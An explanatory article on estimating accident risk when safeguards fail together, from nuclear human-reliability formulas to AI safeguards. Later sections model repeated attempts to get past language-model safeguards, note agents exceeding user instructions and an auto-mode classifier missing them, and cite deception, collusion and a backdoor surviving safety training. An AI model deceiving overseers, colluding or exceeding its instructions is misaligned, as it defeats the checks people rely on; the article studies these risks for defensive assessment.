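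Many users also let some commands run without reviewing them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Human review doesn't cover these commands, so its PFD is irrelevant to them.

### The THERP dependence formulas

Nuclear engineers have long had formulas for human errors that depend on each other, from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out THERP for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. In one of their examples, someone who fails to open one valve is certain to fail to open a second.

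Most cases lie somewhere between this and independence, and THERP divides the range into five levels. If *N* is the basic probability of an error, without any influence from what came before, the probability of an error after an earlier failure is:

| Dependence | Formula | *N* = 0.1 | *N* = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.151 |
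| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as one formula:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{earlier failure}) = a + (1-a)N$$

The degree of dependence *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read the formula is that the earlier failure causes the next one with probability *a*, and otherwise the person errs at the usual rate. The conditional probability of the next failure therefore cannot be lower than *a*. Under moderate dependence (*a* = 1/7), reducing the operator's usual error probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the conditional probability only from 0.229 to 0.151.

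These weights have no documented basis. Swain and Guttmann were open about how much of their work rested on judgement, and they thought the best method was to take conditional probabilities from actual data. In their handbook, they recommended revising the weights when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park have begun to collect such data from student operators on a simplified nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimate degrees of dependence between 20% and 100%, most far above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 participants. Their list also includes only pairs with at least one joint failure, so the estimates are probably biased upward.

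The formulas were made for successive human actions, not for a person who follows a machine, but some of the reasoning still applies. According to Whaley and Kelly, a second human error becomes more likely if the first came from misunderstanding the situation, but not if it was a slip. A filter that misjudges a command resembles the first case, because its approval can mislead the operator. A visible crash of the filter's computer is more like a slip, and might even make the operator more alert. But a filter and an operator are not two members of one crew with the same training, and nobody has tested whether 1/7 is a sensible weight for them.

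Newer guidance from the American regulator, the NRC, relies less on fixed weights. The analyst first decides whether two failures are independent or completely dependent. If they are neither, the analyst can make a rough screening estimate or work out in detail how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. The detailed analysis is easier to apply to a filter than fixed weights are. The analyst asks what the operator sees, knows and expects after the filter has approved a hazardous command.

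### Scenario A with a dependent operator

With the wrong pressure limit included and an independent operator, Scenario A caused 1 × 0.1 × 0.00108, or 0.00011, accidents a year. Moderate dependence on the filter replaces 0.1 with 0.229:

$$1 \times 0.229 \times 0.00108 \approx 0.00025$$

Scenario A then causes an accident about once in 4,000 years instead of once in 9,000. Low dependence would give 0.00016 accidents a year and high dependence 0.00059. Complete dependence would give 0.00108, slightly more than the 0.001 before the owner installed the filter, because the filter would stop 99% of the hazardous commands but the operator would no longer stop any of the rest.

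This adjustment applies only to the commands that the filter misses. If the filter also made the operator less attentive in general, accidents that the filter doesn't protect against would become more frequent too. A PFD of 0.229 for every alarm would raise the combined frequency of Scenarios B and D from 0.0003 to 0.00069 accidents a year, a larger increase than in Scenario A.

### Evidence for a lower or higher level

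Moderate dependence is a cautious choice made without data, and there is a serious argument that it is too cautious. Whaley and Kelly consider independence the normal case for whole tasks, as opposed to single steps such as pressing a button, and want a specific reason before an analyst assumes dependence. Their example is a reactor that lost coolant during a shutdown. Operators might have disbelieved the falling coolant level at first, but the pumps would then have begun to malfunction and set off further alarms. Whaley and Kelly therefore treat the later task of injecting water as independent of the earlier misjudgement.

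The plant's pressure alarm is new information of this kind, because it comes from a sensor that the filter does not use. But new information removes the dependence only if the operator believes it. An owner who wants to use 0.145 or even 0.1 should therefore show that operators act on the alarm when they know the filter has approved the command.

A simulator can test this. The instructor picks hazardous commands that the filter actually misses, lets the operators see its approval, and counts how often they fail to lower the pressure in time. If they failed in 14 of 100 exercises, the 95% upper bound on their conditional failure probability would be about 0.21, which is below the moderate level. If they failed in 40, the degree of dependence would be (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or one third, and the owner should move towards the high level. The exercises would understate how often operators fail in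 practice, because people in a simulator expect trouble.

The same calculation for Anthropic's testers, with their overall PFD of 0.86 as *N*, gives a degree of dependence of about 62%, though six catches are compatible with any degree from roughly 20% to 85%. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to assume low dependence merely because a person and a model work differently.

The high level is warranted without any test when, for example, a reviewer sees only the filter's summary of a command, or records show that operators dismissed genuine alarms because the filter had flagged nothing.

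### Keeping the reviewer independent

The reviewer should see the command and the plant's readings, and form a judgement before learning the filter's decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution for a machine reviewer. The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a dangerous command. Such explanations can also persuade human reviewers. Separate screens may help too. In Yang and Park's preliminary results, dependence between two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when they used different parts of the display.

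A reviewer adds most when they have information that is unavailable to the filter. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The user knows what they meant by an instruction such as "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). Anthropic therefore warns that the classifier does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

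Users have to keep reviewing carefully, which is difficult by the 50th prompt. Asking them for fewer, larger decisions may help, because they reject plans much more often than single commands, although rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach. In the plant, a monthly drill would give the operator 12 simulated dangerous situations a year in addition to the 0.31 real ones, and the results would show whether the PFD of 0.1 still holds.

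Adding more people helps less than it seems to. Under the SPAR-H rule for colleagues who check work over the operator's shoulder, dependence is at least moderate for the second checker and at least high for the third, unless the analyst can justify a lower level. A third checker with a basic error probability of 0.1 would therefore miss at least 55% of the errors that everyone before them missed.

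## Putting the parts into one estimate with its uncertainty

An accident estimate for a plant with a learned safeguard takes seven steps, shown here with the example plant's figures:

1. List the scenarios and how often each one starts. The plant has one hazardous command a year (A), 0.1 losses of cooling water (B) and 0.05 false low pressure readings (C).
2. Mark which safeguards can act in each scenario, and on what share of the demands. The filter covers all of A and none of B or C. The operator gets no alarm in C. The trip can act in every scenario.
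3. Give each safeguard the probability that it fails on the demands that earlier safeguards have missed. In A, the operator responds after the filter has approved the command, so 0.229 replaces 0.1.
4. Name the causes that can disable several safeguards, and count each cause once. A wrong pressure limit disables the filter and the trip together, so both fail with probability 0.00108 instead of 0.0001.
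5. Add the accidents that the new safeguard starts. The filter wrongly blocks a needed cooling command 0.2 times a year (D).
6. Multiply the figures within each scenario and add up the results.
7. Vary the inputs, and report a range with the total.

| Scenario | Events per year | Filter and trip fail | Operator fails | Accidents per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: hazardous command | 1 | 0.00108 | 0.229 | 0.00025 |
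| B: loss of cooling water | 0.1 | 0.01 (trip only) | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| C: pressure sensor reads low | 0.05 | 0.01 (trip only) | not counted | 0.0005 |
| D: filter blocks cooling | 0.2 | 0.01 (trip only) | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | 0.00105 |

The filter has cut the plant's accident frequency by about a third, from once in 625 years to about once in 950. Multiplying the old total by the filter's PFD overstated this as a hundredfold cut.

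Analysts can easily skip steps 3 to 5 because the old risk model does not include what the filter changes. NRC guidance lists ways a plant change can alter a risk model, including new initiating events, new common-cause failures, different dependencies and changed human actions. The filter has caused all four of these changes in the example plant.

Step 2 can matter just as much in a real design. In *Différences entre approches semi-quantitative et quantitative pour l'évaluation probabiliste des risques technologiques*, Rosner, Brissaud and colleagues (2015) analysed a vessel that separates gas from liquids and can release gas if its pressure rises too high. An alarm with an operator, an automatic shutdown and a pair of relief valves protect it, and a quick scoring method gives them PFDs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. The control loop fails 0.1 times a year, and all three safeguards can act when it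 does, so these failures cause 0.00001 releases a year. Only the relief valves help in a fire, so fires, which occur 0.005 times a year, cause 0.0005 releases a year, fifty times as many. The researchers also analysed the vessel with fault trees and event trees, and the results differed from the quick method's by up to a factor of ten.

### What would change the total

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the total. For the example plant, it shows where the owner's spending would reduce accident risk the most.

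| Improvement | Accidents per year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter's own errors cut to a tenth | 0.00103 | −2% |
| Half as many wrongly blocked cooling commands | 0.00095 | −10% |
| Probability of a wrong pressure limit halved | 0.00089 | −15% |
| Trip's own failures halved | 0.00068 | −35% |
| Separate pressure sensor for the alarm | 0.00060 | −43% |

A filter ten times better would hardly change the total, because the wrong pressure limit causes more than 90% of the accidents in Scenario A, and Scenario A accounts for only a quarter of the total. Checking the limit helps in all four scenarios, because the trip always depends on it.

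The same method can test the assumptions behind the estimate:

| Different assumption | Accidents per year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low dependence of the operator on the filter | 0.00096 | −9% |
| High dependence | 0.00139 | +33% |
| Complete dependence | 0.00188 | +80% |
| Trip fails on 10% of the filter's own misses | 0.00123 | +18% |
| 5% of the sensor faults in C also disable the trip | 0.0035 | +236% |

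With complete dependence, the plant would have more accidents than it had without the filter. But the last row, which doesn't involve the filter, matters most. The estimate assumes that whatever makes the controller's pressure sensor read low leaves the trip's sensor unaffected. For their vessel, Rosner and colleagues assume instead that 5% of each pressure sensor's failures disable all the pressure sensors, including those of the control loop and the automatic shutdown. If that held for the example plant, Scenario C alone would cause 0.003 accidents a year. The owner should therefore find out whether the two sensors are of the same type, and whether the same person calibrates them, before spending anything on a better filter.

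### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Sometimes an analyst knows the PFDs but has no idea how the failures are related. Two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails by itself. The joint probability therefore always lies within the *Fréchet bounds*:

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

For small PFDs, the lower bound is 0. If the analyst can rule out negative dependence, the lower bound rises to the product $p_1p_2$. With three or more safeguards, the upper bound is still the smallest PFD.

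For the example plant, the upper bounds are 0.01 accidents a year in A, 0.001 in B, 0.0005 in C and 0.002 in D, or 0.0135 in total. If there is no negative dependence, the lower bound is 0.00081. The estimate of 0.00105 is close to the bottom of this range, so it relies heavily on what the owner knows about the safeguards. The upper bound for the plant without the filter is 0.0115, so an owner who knew nothing about the dependence could not show that the filter makes the plant safer.

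Partial knowledge gives a narrower range. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that accepts a range for each PFD and for the correlation between the failures. The joint probability never falls when any of these rises, so the low ends of the ranges give its minimum and the high ends its maximum. For two safeguards with PFDs between 0.005 and 0.02 and a correlation between 0 and 0.2, the joint probability is between 0.000025 and 0.0043. The method also replaces impossible results with the Fréchet bounds. Without this correction, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 with a correlation of −1 would give a negative joint probability.

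### When two PFDs share one unknown

Suppose two filters have the same PFD, but the owner doesn't know what it is. It is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, and in either case the filters fail independently. The average PFD is 0.0505, and squaring it gives 0.0026. But the joint failure probability is either 0.001² = 0.000001 or 0.1² = 0.01, and the average of these is 0.0050, almost twice as high. In general,

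$$E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

This formula resembles Eckhardt and Lee's formula for difficulty, but here the variance comes from the owner's incomplete knowledge of each filter's fixed PFD. In their formula, it comes from differences in difficulty between demands, which testing can't remove and which would make safeguards fail together even if the owner knew every probability exactly. Here, a few hundred test demands would show which PFD is right, and the joint probability would then be either 0.000001 or 0.01, not 0.0050.

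The two effects can occur together. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call the correlation between failures lower-level dependence and the link between uncertain probabilities upper-level dependence. They find that either can change the result greatly. The wrong pressure limit is an extreme case of a shared unknown, and an analyst who has already included it as a shared cause would count it twice by adding it again here.

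Nuclear engineers call the effect of a shared unknown the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. According to guidance from EPRI, a research institute of the American electric power industry, it arises because analysts use the same pooled records to estimate the failure rate of, for example, every pump of one type. If the records are misleading, the estimates for all the pumps are wrong in the same direction.

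The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the shared value is. Analysts often describe an uncertain PFD with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the PFD follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For two safeguards, the average joint probability is then $e^{\sigma^2}$ times the product of their average PFDs, and for three the factor is $e^{3\sigma^2}$.

| 90% range of the shared PFD | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
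| --- | --- | --- |
| Median divided or multiplied by 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| Median divided or multiplied by 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| Median divided or multiplied by 10 | 7.1 times | 360 times |

In several nuclear plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correction raised the total by less than 10%, because few of the important accident sequences combined components that shared an estimate. The correction can be large for the simultaneous rupture of several valves. A new learned safeguard is more like the valves, since its PFD may be uncertain by a factor of ten and its backup may come from the same supplier.

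Wilson and Hunt (2000) object that the correction is too pessimistic, and that treating the data as uncorrelated gives a more realistic result that still overestimates failures. Whether they are right depends partly on what the spread in the records represents. If every pump of a type has the same unknown failure rate, the correction is exact. If the spread instead reflects real differences between pumps, learning that one pump is bad gives little information about the next, and the product of the averages is nearly right. Two copies of one trained model clearly have the same PFD on the same demands, but it is less obvious whether two models from different suppliers do.

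### Reporting a range

EPRI's guidance distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers, such as the trip's PFD. *Model uncertainty* concerns the assumptions, such as how far the operator depends on the filter. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns what the analysis leaves out, such as an intruder who takes over both the controller and the filter.

The usual method for parameter uncertainty is *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. PFDs that depend on the same unknown must use the same draw of it in each repetition. The analyst then reports the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

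The example plant is simple enough that most of this can be done by hand. If the pressure limit is right, the total is about 0.082 accidents a year times the probability that the trip fails for reasons specific to it. Suppose this probability has a mean of 0.009 and a 90% range from 0.0024 to 0.022. The total then has a mean of 0.00074 accidents a year and a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.0018. If the limit is wrong, the trip and the filter never work, and the plant has 0.31 accidents a year, or about one every three years.

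A 90% range would not show the second case, which has a probability of only 0.001 but contributes almost a third of the overall mean of 0.00105. A simulation of 1,000 runs also has a 37% chance of never drawing a wrong limit, and the mean would then come out near 0.00074. So that readers know to check the pressure limit first, the owner should report the two cases separately: "probably between 0.0002 and 0.0018 accidents a year, with one chance in a thousand of an accident every three years because the pressure limit is wrong".

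The mean still belongs in the report, because the NRC compares means with its acceptance guidelines. For model uncertainty, it is clearer to show the total under each reasonable assumption, as in the second sensitivity table, than to average over them. Completeness uncertainty has no distribution to sample from, so the analyst can only list the scenarios that the estimate omits.

The range also needs updating once the safeguard is in use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a numerical example of a learned perception system that guides a vehicle, and a safeguard that disengages the system when the vehicle strays too far. After a change allowed the vehicle to stray further before the safeguard acted, operating data raised the estimated probability of an accident from 0.000016 to 0.000024. The official risk category stayed the same, so an owner who reported only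 the category would have missed the 49% increase.

### When no joint failure has occurred

If two safeguards never fail together in a test, the test-size rule gives a 95% upper bound on their joint failure probability, which is about 0.005 for 560 demands. The test doesn't justify entering zero or the product of their PFDs instead. If either safeguard's PFD is below the upper bound, that PFD is the better bound.

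Such a bound may be far too pessimistic if the owner has good reasons to expect fewer joint failures. *Bayesian inference* can combine those reasons with the test result, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible value of the unknown. Few people can honestly supply one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution that agrees with them, and uses the most pessimistic result.

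Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before the test, that the joint failure probability is no higher than 0.0001. The most pessimistic prior puts that 90% at exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% at about 0.002, which is high enough to matter but would still give the system a one-in-three chance of getting through 560 demands without a joint failure. After a test with no joint failure, the expected joint probability is 0.00017. An assessor who was only 50% sure would get about 0.0006. Both figures are well below 0.005, but they are averages, not 95% bounds. They differ only because of the assessor's initial confidence, so the report must give the reasons for that confidence.

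Operating records can later replace some of this judgement, provided they contain enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can allow or override a vehicle's planned movement. Its example log has 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two misses. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, an assessor would not know how many were misses. The paper shows that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In the example plant, misses belong in Scenario A and wrong blocks in Scenario D, so a combined count would be useless for either.

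Someone also has to determine whether each intervention was necessary, which is hard because the intervention changes what happens next. If a car brakes and nothing hits it, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest using the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but warn that the answer depends on the simulation. The owner's log should therefore include the plant's readings at every decision.

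### Repairing faults after they appear

The estimate so far treats the filter's PFD as constant, but owners usually correct a program when it fails. Bishop uses this to argue for much lower accident figures than testing alone can support. As in his airliner example, he multiplies dangerous failures by $p$, the probability that such a failure leads to an accident. Here he also asks how many failures can happen before engineers have removed all the faults.

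Let $f$ be the probability that a failure leads to a successful repair, meaning that engineers find the fault and correct it. A fault then causes an average of $1/f$ failures before it is gone. With $N$ dangerous faults, the expected number of accidents over the whole life of the fleet is

$$\text{accidents} \le \frac{Np}{f}$$

The formula no longer contains the failure rate. A fault that shows up often causes its failures sooner than one that shows up rarely, but the expected number of failures before repair is the same. This holds only if nobody uses the software between a failure and the attempt to repair it, so an airline would have to ground its fleet after each failure.

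In Bishop's avionics example, the software has one dangerous fault, engineers repair it after one failure in ten, and one failure in a thousand becomes an accident. The fleet can expect 10 failures and 0.01 accidents over its life. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the figures rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents, so there is still about a 98% chance that the fault never causes an accident. Averaged over five years in which sales are steady and the fleet grows, the accident rate is at most 1.3 per billion flight hours, close to the aviation target of one. Without repairs, the bound would be 100 per billion.

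Although the average accident rate is low, the rate may be as high as 100 per billion hours until the fault is gone, so the first passengers could face a hundred times the target rate. Bishop acknowledges this, and notes that neither standards nor regulators allow such arguments. He suggests claiming that the software has no dangerous faults, and using the model as a backup in case that claim is wrong.

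Introducing a system gradually can limit the early risk. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes justifying only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then using that experience to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the lowest probability of failure-free future operation consistent with an assessor's beliefs. An assessor would need this figure at each stage of such a plan.

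The model is of little use for a single example plant, because the filter misses only one hazardous command in a hundred years, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. A thousand plants with the same filter would record ten misses a year. About one miss in forty becomes an accident, so without repairs these plants would have about 5 accidents of the Scenario A type in 20 years. If the filter had a single fault and $f$ were 0.1, the bound would be 1 × 0.025 / 0.1 = 0.25 accidents. With 20 faults the bound would be 5, which is no lower than the estimate without repairs. Engineers can sometimes estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from experience with similar ones, but it is hard to say what would count as one fault in a trained model.

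Bishop also assumes that repairs add no new faults. Retraining may well violate this, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for all its decisions. A filter retrained to block one missed command might start to miss another that it used to block. If each successful repair adds an average of $r$ new faults, the bound becomes

$$\frac{Np}{f(1-r)}$$

The bound doubles when $r$ is 0.5, and there is no bound when $r$ is 1 or more. There seem to be no published measurements of $r$ for learned safeguards. An owner could estimate $r$ by running the old and new versions on the same large set of hazardous commands and counting those that only the new version misses.

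An old version's good safety record gives only limited reason to trust a new version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers an assessor who is 80% confident that a new version of a self-driving car is safer than the old one. Under the most pessimistic prior, safe driving by the old version at first raises confidence in the new one, but after very many safe miles, more safe driving lowers that confidence. The better the old version has proved to be, the more the assessment depends on the possibility that the new one is worse.

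After the filter misses a command, the owner could block that command with a fixed rule instead of retraining the filter. This would leave the trained model unchanged, which comes closer to Bishop's assumption, but the rule might sometimes block a command that the reactor needs.

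## How AI risk assessments combine safeguards today

The owner of the example plant had a short list of scenarios, conventional failure figures for the operator and the trip, and a filter that engineers could test on simulated commands. Assessors of a self-driving car, a language-model service or an AI agent have much less to start from.

AI risk assessors have no tables of typical failure rates for learned components, like the one that gives 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. They also cannot calculate a rate from the failure rates of a component's parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts.

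The list of hazards is also open-ended. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted the process industry's hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to an underwater robot that docks itself. Besides the robot's hardware and software, they examined how developers collected and labelled the training data and what happens inside the trained model. This added causes such as labelling mistakes and deliberately contaminated data, which a study of the finished robot could miss.

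Frequent updates shorten the time for which any estimate stays valid. A company may replace a language model several times a year, while a plant can use the same trip for decades. Wisakanto and colleagues compare AI risk assessment to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

The largest difference from self-driving cars is that a language model's users, or the model itself when it acts as an agent, can choose the demands on its safeguards. Some users look for weaknesses in the service, and an agent may try another approach after a safeguard blocks its first one. Roads and weather can be difficult for a self-driving car, but they occur independently of its weaknesses.

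### Repeated attempts

Someone who can keep trying may eventually get past even a reliable safeguard. If a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.01 and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%. A second safeguard helps a great deal if it fails independently, but much less if it tends to miss the same attempts:

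| Safeguards | Both fail on one attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One that misses 1% | – | 63% |
| Two that miss 1% each, independently | 0.0001 | 1% |
| The second misses 10% of what the first misses | 0.001 | 10% |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 0.005 | 39% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a safeguard fails on 10% of attempts at one in ten harmful tasks and never fails on the others. It misses 1% of attempts on average, but someone with a randomly chosen task has only about a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent would overstate that chance as 63%. If people learn from each refusal, however, their later attempts may succeed more often than the earlier ones, and even 63% could be too low. Assuming that different safeguards fail independently of each other usually understates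 the risk.

The number of attempts depends partly on the company that runs the service, because it can detect misuse and close accounts. Let *b* be the probability that a blocked attempt leads to a ban. The probability that an account gets a harmful answer before it is banned is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

If one blocked attempt in ten leads to a ban, the user's chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, however many times they try. Doubling the ban rate to 20% would lower this to about 5%, as would halving the safeguard's miss rate. But this assumes that bans keep people out. Someone who came back with nine more accounts would have a 62% chance of succeeding, about the same as with 100 attempts and no bans.

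Bans also affect innocent users. If the safeguard wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand, and a tenth of those blocks led to a ban, a user who sent 1,000 harmless requests in a year would have about a 10% chance of being banned in that year.

An assessor therefore needs to estimate how many people will try, how often each will try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Which quantity to calculate from these estimates depends on the harm. If ten people make 100 attempts each, nobody is banned and each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the expected number of successes is 10, but only 6.3 people are expected to succeed at least once. The expected number of people is the right measure if a single answer gives someone all the help they need.

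### Alignment techniques that fail together

Some safeguards are built into the model. Alignment techniques try to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, and developers often hope that several imperfect techniques together will be enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the probability that every technique fails depends on whether the failures are independent. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and any one of them is sufficient for safety, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

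To find out where real techniques lie between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- *Cost*: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for instance by accepting a less capable system.
- *Capability*: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception*: models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
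- *Collusion*: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- *Evaluation*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- *Generalisation*: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
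| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Trains it on another model's ratings, based on written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
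| Representation engineering | Finds and alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger one learns from the results | Cost, generalisation |

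The first three techniques in the table require few resources and work with today's training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai reached these classifications by argument rather than measurement, and call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also does not show how likely each condition is, or how often a technique fails when the condition holds, so readers cannot calculate a joint failure probability from it.

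Finding shared causes can still help an analyst. Suppose there is a 1% chance that models generalise dangerously, that this would defeat all ten techniques in the earlier example, and that the techniques otherwise fail independently. The joint failure probability is then about 0.01, a hundred million times the product of the individual failure probabilities. As with the plant's pressure limit, adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

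Dung and Mai would often add a less reliable technique with different weaknesses rather than a more reliable one with the same weaknesses. If the existing technique fails with probability 0.1, and a second fails independently with probability 0.2, both fail with probability 0.02. If the second instead fails with probability 0.05, but only when the first does, both fail with probability 0.05. Not every combination is possible, however. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its skills and its alignment together, whereas current models learn most of their skills before alignment training.

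Some experimental evidence suggests that safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training together failed to remove a "backdoor" that made a model misbehave when a certain trigger appeared.

### Quantitative models of misuse

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, come closer to the calculation for the plant. Their method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the annual harm from a given kind of misuse as

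number of actors × attempts per actor × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Analysts estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds by dividing it into steps that must all succeed. They first estimate every quantity without AI, then ask experts how the estimates would change if people had access to a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The September 2026 workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* presents this as one of two main approaches to modelling AI risk. The other sets risk thresholds using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the events that influence it.

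Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates. They treat dependence in several ways.

Each step's probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps, so multiplying the estimates is correct in principle, but it is difficult to get experts to give the right conditional probabilities. Suppose one actor in ten is skilled and succeeds at each of three steps with probability 0.8, while the others succeed with probability 0.1. An expert who pictured the average actor at every step would estimate 0.17 each time, which gives 0.17³, or 0.005, for all three. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.052, about ten times as high. Skilled actors make up nearly half of those who complete the first step and a larger share of those who complete the second, so the conditional probability of success rises from 0.17 at the first step to 0.43 at the second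 and 0.71 at the third.

The network can include such a shared cause by making several steps depend on the actor's skill. Where analysts suspect dependence but cannot name the cause, they could model the dependence with statistical functions called *copulas*. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their application to cyber offence for simplicity.

When an actor has several alternative routes to the same goal, the model treats their outcomes as independent unless the routes share steps. If two routes each succeed with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 51% if they are independent, but only 30% if they always succeed or fail together. For two successive steps with the same probabilities, the chance that both succeed is 9% if they are independent and 30% if they always succeed or fail together. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore lead to overestimating the risk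 from alternative routes and underestimating the risk from successive steps.

Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out the relationship between the number of actors and the probability of success, although more people may try something that is likely to work. Suppose 100 attempts a year with a 1% success rate and 1,000 attempts a year with a 10% success rate are equally likely. The expected number of successes is then 50.5 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate (550 × 0.055) gives only about 30.

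A Monte Carlo simulation produces the final uncertainty range. Each run draws all its estimates from one expert, so that expert's optimism or pessimism affects every step together. This accounts for the kind of shared unknown that increased the average joint probability for two filters with the same uncertain PFD.

The estimates still depend on judgement. In one check, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities and their stated reasons before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer noticing altered numbers does not show that the original ones were accurate.

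Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists and averaged the answers. Estimates based on two different tests of similar skills differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But five specialists played by one model may share errors, just as safeguards built on one model may miss the same inputs. Averaging would not remove a shared error, and the estimates would still look consistent.

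### Bands instead of point estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues aim to cover many more kinds of harm, but less precisely. Assessors use their spreadsheet to work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and the parts of society it might damage. For each scenario, the assessors choose a severity and a likelihood from fixed scales. The likelihood bands are at least a factor of ten wide, because the researchers think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would give a false impression of precision.

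The method can also divide a scenario into conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Assessors have to decide for themselves how the steps depend on each other and how many opportunities for harm there will be. The spreadsheet helps them look for interactions between properties of a system, and more formal models, such as Bayesian networks, are optional. Assessors can therefore consider dependence without a statistician, but two careful teams may treat it quite differently.

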